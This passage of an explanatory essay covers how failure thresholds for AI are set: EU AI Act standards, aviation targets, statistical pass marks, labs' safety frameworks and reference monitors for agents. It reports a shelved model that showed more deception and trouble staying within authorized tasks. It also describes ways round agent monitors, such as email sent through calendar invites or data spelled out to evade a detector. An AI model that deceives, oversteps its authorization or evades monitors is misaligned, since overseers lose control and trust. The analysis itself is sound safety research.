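Harmonised standards could narrow the provider's choice. The European Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it fits the law. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that it complies unless they find evidence otherwise.

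One standard, EN 18286, gained this status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organizes its work but doesn't limit how often its system may fail. The standards on accuracy and robustness are much further behind. DIN, Germany's standards body, opened its projects for them only on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* page for accuracy and its page on robustness.

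The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is further along. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". According to a note in the draft, a test report "may contain statistical analysis", which is weak wording given that the law requires probabilistic thresholds.

Checklists can make it harder to see that nobody has set a pass mark. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists yes-or-no items such as whether a provider has documented its system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A system that wrongly refuses a third of good borrowers would get a "yes" on that item if its provider documented the figure. The formula in Governance-as-Code produces a threshold, but somebody still has to choose its minimum.

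Whoever writes the standards will strongly influence what "appropriate" means. To save time, CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies, decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its final vote if the first consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary, and says that any comments from the consultation will be left for the standard's next version. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has since pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed.

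### When the high-risk rules begin

Many guides to the AI Act still give 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules begin. That was the original date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
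| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the amending law, the delay was due partly to the late standards and partly to countries that were slow to set up their national authorities. The high-risk rules are no longer moving into full enforcement, although Levy and Perl described the Act that way in their April 2026 proposal for regulating AI.

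Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their providers significantly change the design. If the lender's program is on sale before December 2027 and stays the same, Article 9 may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

### How aviation uses its target

People who want numerical limits for AI often point to aviation, where regulators expect each type of catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. According to the official guidance on certifying large aircraft, airliners historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and divided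 this rate equally among them to get the limit of one per billion hours for each.

The target is based on accident records, a rough assumption, and a decision about how much risk passengers should bear. Most uses of AI have no comparable records.

For mechanical and electronic parts, engineers can combine the known failure rates of components to estimate whether a design meets the target. They can't do this for software, which doesn't wear out and fails only when an input reaches a mistake in it. Testing whether software meets the target would take far too long, as Butler and Finelli showed.

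Aviation relies on a strict development process instead. Engineers judge how serious each function's failure would be and assign its software a level from A to E. The DO-178 standard lists what developers must do at each level but sets no failure rate for any level. At level A, they must trace every requirement to the code and back, and test every condition in every decision.

Suppose the loan program approved applicants who score at least 20 and haven't recently defaulted. Developers at level A would need to test an applicant who meets both conditions and is approved, one whose only problem is a score below 20, and one whose only problem is a recent default. These tests show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

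Levy and Perl cite a 2011 paper by the computer scientist John Rushby for the claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified this way. That claim doesn't cover crashes in which the software met flawed requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did what its requirements specified, but those requirements let it act on readings from a single faulty sensor, and Boeing hadn't classified such a malfunction as catastrophic.

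The process also works poorly for neural networks. Processing a single image can run every line of the code that computes a network, so engineers learn almost nothing about the millions of learned weights from complete code coverage. They can't trace a requirement such as "recognize pedestrians" to particular weights either. Aviation shows that an industry can agree on a number and design to it, but not that anyone can verify a rate of one in a billion for a learned system.

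### Letting an authority set the limit

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs, ε, over which it applies. The developer would then run a statistical test to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system would pass only if that bound was no higher than δ. They favor a test called RoMA, which estimates the probability of rare failures from a fitted normal curve.

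Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for faster travel. Engineers can't calculate the right trade-off, so Levy and Perl say the authority should make it publicly, before the test, and record its reasons. Anyone could then repeat the test against the same δ and ε and possibly overturn the certificate, which they couldn't do with a provider's statement that its risks are acceptable.

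Their example is an automatic emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide the risk among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and require that

ω₁ × P₁ + ω₂ × P₂ + ω₃ × P₃ ≤ δ

where each P is the failure rate under one condition and each ω is the share of driving time with that condition. Suppose glare is present 5 percent of the time, scratches 1 percent and noise always. The authority could allow 10 failures per billion hours in glare, 20 with scratches and 0.3 from noise, because 0.05 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.3 = 1.

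The example shows how an authority could turn one limit into several smaller ones, but Levy and Perl report no test of a real braking system. They also compare a limit per hour with RoMA's estimate of the probability of failure per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If a single misread image counted as a failure and every image were independent, the limit per image would be about one in 108 trillion. A real system combines many images before it brakes, so the right conversion depends on its design.

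A single rate doesn't show who suffers the failures. A braking system could meet its overall limit while missing wheelchair users far more often than other pedestrians, and Levy and Perl leave fairness outside their framework. An acceptable rate is also harder to name for some harms than for others. Engineers are used to discussing how often brakes may fail, but few officials would want to announce how many wrongful arrests are acceptable. Levy and Perl would answer that a system in use already has some rate of wrongful arrests, even if no one announces it. But they admit that many uses of AI have neither an accident record nor a public consensus to start from.

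A more serious problem for the proposal is that RoMA covers only random disturbances. Levy and Perl expect a certificate to serve as evidence under Article 15, but the article also requires resilience against people who deliberately design inputs to fool the system. A certificate could therefore support part of a provider's case, but the provider would need other evidence about attacks.

The choice of ε can invalidate the guarantee as well. If the braking system is sold mostly in a sunny region with glare 15 percent of the time, the same three failure rates add up to two failures per billion hours, twice the limit. When RoMA's statistical assumption fails, Levy and Perl also suggest narrowing ε until the test works. They would require the developer to list the excluded conditions, but those could be the ones that cause accidents.

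These problems don't justify letting the developer choose δ. An authority could adopt the two-stage idea without RoMA by simply counting failures when the limit is high enough to test.

### What a pass mark costs

After an authority sets the acceptable failure rate, it must still decide how many failures to allow in the test. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the test has 1,000 trials. A cautious authority might require 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent.

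A system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time averages 10 failures in 1,000 trials. It fails 4 or fewer times in about 3 percent of such tests, and 5 or fewer times in about 7 percent. To keep the chance of wrongly passing this system below 5 percent, the authority can allow at most 4 failures.

Good systems can fail under this rule. A system with a true rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, fails the test about 56 percent of the time. If the authority allows 10 failures instead, that system almost always passes, but a system with a true rate of 1.5 percent also passes about 12 percent of the time.

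A lenient authority might fail a system only when it is 95 percent confident that the rate is *above* 1 percent, which would allow up to 15 failures. The table shows how often different systems would pass under each rule.

| True failure rate | Up to 4 failures allowed | Up to 10 allowed | Up to 15 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 99% | over 99.9% |
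| 1% | 3% | 58% | 95% |
| 1.5% | under 0.1% | 12% | 57% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | 1% | 15% |

Statistics can't determine which column to use. With 4 failures allowed, the provider has to prove that its system is good enough, and with 15 the authority has to prove that it isn't. The limit of 4 makes sense for emergency brakes, where a bad system can kill people. For a program that sorts photographs, it would mostly keep useful products off the market.

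More trials reduce both kinds of mistake, but the burden of proof affects whether a provider wants to pay for them. Under the strict rule, the provider of a good system benefits from a larger test. With 10,000 trials, the rule allows 83 failures, and a system with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent passes nearly every time. The lenient rule instead rewards the provider of a bad system for running a smaller test. With only 100 trials, it allows 3 failures, and a system that fails 3 percent of the time, three times the limit, passes 65 percent of the time. With 1,000 trials, that system would almost never pass.

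Any of these rules is weaker if a provider can retake the test. A system with a true rate of 1 percent has about a 3 percent chance of passing the strict test once, but a 25 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh samples. An authority therefore needs to know about the failed attempts too. Article 9 doesn't currently specify a confidence level, a number of trials or a limit on retests, so the provider chooses these as well as the threshold.

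### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

The developers of the most capable models publish their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. Most thresholds in these safety frameworks describe what a model could help someone do, rather than how often it fails.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model. The definition doesn't specify how many novices must succeed with the model's help, or how much higher their success rate must be than without it. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

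Thresholds for automated AI research tend to be more numerical. One of OpenAI's tests for its "Critical" level is whether a model can produce a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold at two average years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective training computation, a measure that also counts better methods, grew 35-fold in an average year, so two years' progress is roughly a 1,000-fold increase. Someone still has to estimate how fast the field is moving to apply these thresholds.

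Test scores can also serve as early warnings. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" in words, and the company sets alert thresholds on its tests so that a model should cross them before it reaches those levels. A high score leads to closer examination and does not automatically decide the outcome.

Companies, like regulators, have to choose where to put the burden of proof. In tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold for stricter protections, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied them anyway. If it had required proof of danger first, it could have decided not to apply them on the same scores.

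Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, sets one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and another for help with novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

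A company can also change what follows from crossing a threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy promised to hold back a model until the required safeguards were ready. Version 3 no longer commits the company to do this regardless of what its competitors do, and relies more on published reports about risks and plans. A threshold with no fixed consequence gives outsiders information, but it doesn't work as a pass mark.

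Internal standards can still stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) describes the decision, citing the Wall Street Journal's account that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. This is good evidence that the tests influenced a costly decision. But outsiders can't tell from the phrase "fell short" whether OpenAI had a numerical limit, how far the model missed it, or whether an earlier model would have passed.

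The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable tiers of risk, or other suitable criteria, and to allow a safety margin, but they still choose the tiers themselves.

### Numerical limits and false precision

The main argument for numerical limits is that people can check them. If a lender promises a failure rate below 2 percent and an auditor finds 60 failures in 1,000 applications, the lender has clearly broken its promise. If the lender had promised only an "appropriate" rate, it could argue that 6 percent is appropriate for a difficult market. Numbers also let customers compare products and make it harder for a company to quietly relax its standards when a competitor is about to release a product.

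Other industries set limits even on the risk of death. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that any large group of workers should face a yearly risk of death of at most about 1 in 1,000, and members of the public at most about 1 in 10,000. Officials had to make uncomfortable judgments to set these limits, but the public can read and criticize them.

The case against numerical limits is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose a company estimates the yearly probability that its model enables a deadly biological attack by multiplying the probabilities that somebody attempts one, uses the model, gets past its safeguards, and succeeds because of its help, and the result is 1 in 10,000. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 810,000. Independent errors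 would partly cancel out, but a ninefold error would still be quite possible.

If the legal limit were 1 in 5,000, this company would pass, but a slightly more pessimistic analyst could fail it on the same evidence. The company would therefore have a strong reason to hire the more optimistic analyst, and because the result looks exact, readers might not notice how much it depends on that choice.

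Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds for their models, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. The researchers think regulators should eventually set the acceptable risk, and that risk estimates could play a more direct part once they become more reliable.

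This seems right for rare catastrophes, but it is a poor reason to leave numbers out of the rules for ordinary products. A lender makes thousands of decisions, so it can measure a failure rate of 1 or 2 percent without guessing about events that have never occurred. Loan programs have no limit on that rate mostly because nobody has yet made the political decision to set one.

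## Can a system be proved safe if its model can only be tested?

Developers can sometimes prove a limit on what a system can do, even though they have to test any limit on how often it may fail. Suppose the lender uses a language model to answer borrowers' questions and refund fees charged by mistake. The model is an AI agent, meaning that it is set up to act by writing requests, such as "refund $40 to account 1187", which ordinary software carries out.

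The lender puts a small program between the model and that software. The program handles one request at a time:

1. If the request is neither an account lookup nor a refund, refuse it.
2. If it is a refund of more than $100, refuse it.
3. If it is a refund that would bring the day's total above $1,000, refuse it.
4. Otherwise, carry it out and update the day's total.

Refunds can't exceed $1,000 a day, because the total starts at zero and the third rule blocks every refund that would push it past the limit. This proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it covers any text the model could write, including text an attacker tricks it into writing. Likewise, an agent that has no means of sending email can't send any, whatever the model outputs.

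Computer security engineers have called a program like this a reference monitor since the 1970s. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works for an AI agent. The monitor pauses each request and calculates what state the request would leave the system in. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor cancels the request and returns an explanation so the agent can try something else. The guarantee assumes that an attacker can't bypass the monitor or change its policy.

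### Permitted actions can still be bad ones

The agent could refund $100 to ten fraudsters every day and turn away every honest borrower without breaking a rule. It could also give a borrower terrible advice. The lender knows the maximum it can lose through refunds, but still has to test whether the agent makes good decisions within the limits.

Tighter rules leave less room for bad decisions but also make the agent less useful. An agent that can only look up accounts can't refund a fraudster, but it also can't correct a mistaken fee.

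A proof that an agent can't do something also has to cover every way it could do it, through any of its tools or connections. For example, an agent without an email tool might still be able to create calendar invitations, which many calendar programs email to guests. If it can run its own code on a computer with an internet connection, it might contact a mail server directly.

The software that enforces the limit can have bugs, but it is much smaller than the model and doesn't have to be a neural network. Engineers have verified software of this kind. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) cites HACMS, a US military research program that used formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. These components withstood sustained attack by a red team on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The attackers' failure is only a test result, but it suggests that the proofs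 covered properties that matter in practice.

### When the monitor depends on a detector

Many useful policies are less exact than a refund limit. If a company forbids its agent to send personal data to outsiders, for example, the monitor has to use a detector to recognize personal data, and detectors make mistakes.

One option is to turn each of the detector's probabilities into a yes or no. Suppose the detector gives a 45 percent probability that one message contains confidential information and a 25 percent probability that another does. With a cutoff of 50 percent, both messages count as harmless, and the agent is allowed to send them. Yet the probability that at least one contains confidential information could be as high as 70 percent.

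Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on the probability that the whole sequence of actions breaks the policy. In their main example, an agent uses a redaction tool to remove sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to a supplier. File A has a 90 percent chance of containing sensitive data, and file B has a 20 percent chance. The tool fails 10 percent of the time. Sensitive data leaks if file B contains any, or if file A contains any and the tool fails.

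If these events are independent, the probabilities for file A multiply:

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the tool might fail only on files that contain sensitive data, which makes the first figure 0.1 instead of 0.09. Those failures might also never coincide with sensitive data in file B, so that nothing needs to be subtracted for the overlap:

0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30 percent or more would send the file under the first calculation and block it under the second.

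The gap can be much wider. Suppose the agent runs the redaction tool twice on the same file. If the failures were independent, the chance of two would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But a tool that misses an unusual name once will probably miss it again, so the true figure could be 10 percent.

Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. If two files each have a 20 percent chance of containing sensitive data, and we assume they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent. But if both files describe the same client, they may be sensitive in exactly the same cases, which would make the chance only 20 percent.

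### Finding the worst case quickly

The exact method for finding the worst case considers every combination of facts. The example has six yes-or-no facts, counting the intermediate files, so there are 64 combinations. A computer divides the probability among them to make a leak as likely as the known rates allow. With 40 facts there would be about a trillion combinations, too many to check while an agent waits.

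The faster method tracks only how likely each fact is to be true and how likely each pair of facts is to be true together. For 40 facts, that is 820 numbers. Every real set of probabilities produces a valid table of these numbers, but some valid tables don't match any real set. The highest risk among the valid tables may therefore be higher than the highest risk among the real sets, but it can't be lower.

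The researchers tried this on sequences of computer commands from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark. The table shows what share of the actions above the company's risk limit each method blocked.

| Method | Limit of 20% | Limit of 50% | Limit of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier method that allows for correlations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling that assumes independence | 60% | 70% | 64% |
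| A separate yes-or-no cutoff for each fact | 72% | 70% | 94% |

The 100 percent in the first row was guaranteed in advance, because an action counted as above the limit if its exact worst-case risk was, and the new method can never give a figure lower than that risk. Two other results are more informative. The method blocked nothing unnecessarily on this benchmark, and it took 0.2 seconds on average, compared with 1 second for Praline. On another set of tasks, about leaks in cryptographic software, it was about six times slower than Praline.

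These tests were also fairly artificial. The detectors' probabilities and the redaction tool's failure rates were random numbers, not measurements of real tools. The command sequences didn't originally send data to anyone, so the researchers added that step. They left out sequences with more than 12 starting facts and rules, because the exact answer would have taken too long to compute.

### What has to be measured first

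In practice, an engineer would test the redaction tool on files with known contents and use the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate. If the tool failed on 12 of 1,000 files, that bound would be 1.94 percent, the same as for the lender's program. The proof then gives the maximum risk of a leak, provided the tool's true failure rate is no higher than the bound.

An attacker could make that assumption false. Someone who wants to steal phone numbers might trick the agent into spelling them out in words, which the detector may miss far more often than digits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't affect the tools' failure rates, which is a big assumption for an agent that reads email from strangers, and they leave checking it to others.

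The bound also becomes useless over long tasks. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 2 percent chance of containing sensitive data, the worst-case risk is 100 percent. The risk would be 64 percent if the files were independent, but the monitor can't use that figure without evidence that they are.

Somebody also has to describe what every command does to sensitive data. Copying a file is easy to describe, but agents often write and run their own programs, and nobody can describe all of those in advance.

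### Proving most inputs safe and sampling the rest

The other way to combine proof and testing is to divide up the inputs, as Ray and Thakkar do with their toy safety monitor. It receives whole numbers from 1 upwards, each 10 percent less common than the one before, and one call to an automatic solver proves that it can't fail on numbers below 50. The probability of a number of 50 or more is

0.9^49 = 0.0057

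A single proof covers 99.43 percent of inputs, so the failure rate is at most 0.57 percent, even if the program fails on every remaining input.

The rest of the code may contain a calculation that the solver can't handle, and it has to be sampled. If w is the share of inputs left over and p is the failure rate among them, then

overall failure rate = w × p

Suppose 1,000 runs on numbers of 50 or more produce no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate on those numbers, p, is at most 0.3 percent, so the overall failure rate is at most 1.7 in 100,000. The same 1,000 runs on ordinary inputs would show only that the overall rate is at most 0.3 percent, because nearly all of them would test the part the solver had already proved.

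This can make very strict targets achievable. With sampling alone, showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. For the toy monitor, it would take about 17 million. If a proof left only one input in a million uncovered, 3,000 clean runs would be enough.

The tool decides when to stop by looking at its results so far, which would make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. A tester who recalculates a 95 percent interval after every run and stops as soon as it looks good has a new chance to be wrong each time. Ray and Thakkar therefore use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every run, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate. It usually takes somewhat more runs than an ordinary interval to reach the same precision.

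The combined method found the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 programs from a software verification competition, and a method that used only proofs found it for 51. Sampling alone can't give an exact rate, but its interval was narrower than the combined method's on 62 of the programs and wider on the other 64.

The researchers had to assume how often each input to these programs would occur. Nobody can divide a chatbot's prompts into a proved part and a small remainder, but an enforced limit can divide an agent's actions in a similar way. If 99 percent of requests from the lender's agent are lookups, which provably can't move money, testers looking for wrong refunds need to examine only the other 1 percent. But that 1 percent is a measured figure, and a new version of the model might request refunds more often.

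### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from an agent's permissions to its effects on the world. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

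A neural network that steers a warehouse cart makes a simple example. The world model has these assumptions:

- The cart's top speed is 2 meters a second.
- A sensor detects every object ahead.
- The brakes engage within a quarter of a second and then reduce the speed by at least 2 meters a second every second.

Under the specification, the cart must never hit a stationary object ahead of it. A small program therefore applies the brakes whenever the sensor detects something 1.6 meters away. The cart travels at most 0.5 meters before the brakes engage and 1 meter while braking, so it always stops in time, whatever the network outputs.

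Suppose somebody spills water on the floor and the brakes work only half as well. The cart needs 2.5 meters to stop, so it hits the object. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model was wrong. The engineers could have assumed weaker brakes from the start, in line with the cautious world models that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. The cart would then have to start braking 2.6 meters from every object, which might make it useless in a narrow aisle.

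Part of the argument for this approach is that testing has a poor record. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory helped bring the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is more encouraging for warehouse carts, whose loads and brakes engineers can measure, than for chatbots, because nobody has a comparable theory of what people will do with an answer.

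The proposal uses "guarantee" broadly, to include an upper bound on the probability of harm or even an estimate that improves with more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues also think society should ideally decide through collective deliberation how much risk is acceptable.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human experts at nearly any task.) In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a way to avoid verifying a neural network directly. An automated tool examined a small network that had learned to add numbers and wrote ordinary code that used the same method. A verifier then proved the code correct for all numbers, not only those in the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example,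 and the approach works only if someone can extract the network's method. He also argued that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without them are.

### What the critics dispute

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars ruled out certain bugs, but it didn't prove that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

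The problem is much worse in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous pathogens. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

One reader objected that nobody had made the proposal being criticized, and that a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens only needs to compare each order with the list. This is fair, and such a machine would be valuable. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, so whoever writes the specification still has to do the difficult biology of working out which sequences are dangerous.

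In a reply to Dickson's post, Omohundro argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also pointed out that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events. Another commenter answered that engineers rely on experiments for most of their working models because they can't derive them from those laws. If so, many of the numbers in a world model, like the strength of the cart's brakes, come from measurement.

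Another commenter accepted that programmers could prove their software does what they want, but doubted they could prove it harmless to everything else. A program might send a database server a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every other system on the internet that the program could affect.

Omohundro's narrower aim in the same discussion was to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI systems, for example by proving that software can't leak its cryptographic keys. The objections about biology and human behavior hardly affect this aim, because software and keys are already mathematical objects. But as another commenter pointed out, a hostile AI system could act outside the protected infrastructure.

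Dickson also argues that a user can't tell whether a proof about a chatbot applies to the one answering over the internet. That objection is weaker than it was in 2024, because cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve's can now show which model produced a reply. But they can't show that a physical machine matches its blueprint, so inspectors would still have to examine the cart's brakes.

Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. One reason it gives is that systems built only from verified software couldn't compete with generally capable AI.

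### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The largest test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program run by ARIA, a British government research agency. David Dalrymple, who led the writing of the 2024 proposal, launched the program that year. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

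The program has since dropped its plan to fund a specialized machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as program director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The program now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One possible demonstration is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Dalrymple remains a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

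The program is due to end in late 2027. In early December 2026, ARIA was still inviting applications for cybersecurity funding on its *Funded projects* page. The work may later be applied to physical systems in which a verified monitor can hand control from a neural network to a simpler backup, like the cart's brakes. For now, the program mainly uses AI to prove things about other software, a more modest goal than proving that AI itself is safe.

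### Proofs are becoming cheap

The traditional objection to formal verification is that it takes too much work. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Few companies would put that much work into verifying a program they plan to change next month.

AI has greatly weakened this objection. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed a check in Lean, the proof-checking language that Anthropic also used for FlashProve's protocol. Gil Kalai, who has long worked on the problem, wrote about it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (November 2026). In his 2024 reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, and that forecast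 now looks too cautious.

Verifying a large, messy program differs from proving a famous theorem, and software proofs have to change whenever the code does. Still, a system that can settle a major conjecture should be able to do much of the routine work that made seL4 so expensive.

Nobody has to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because a small program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof whether the mistake was accidental or deliberate. Dalrymple also expects proofs to be harder for AI systems to game than tests, because a proof has to cover every case, not just the tested ones.

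An AI system can provably satisfy the wrong specification. Suppose a lender asks for a loan program that provably never approves anyone whose debt exceeds their income. A program that refuses every applicant meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. The lender could also require the program to approve everyone who scores at least 20, but then somebody has to decide whether the score is a good one.

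People don't agree on what it means for a chatbot to be harmless, whereas mathematicians had agreed on what the Hirsch conjecture meant before an AI system disproved it. Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend on specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine these more carefully. The program therefore also funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases in a specification. Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but saw much less evidence that it would help with world models and specifications.

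An AI system could probably take very little time to write the refund monitor for the lender's agent and prove that the monitor enforces the $1,000 limit. The lender would still have to choose the limit and test whether the refunds go to the right people.
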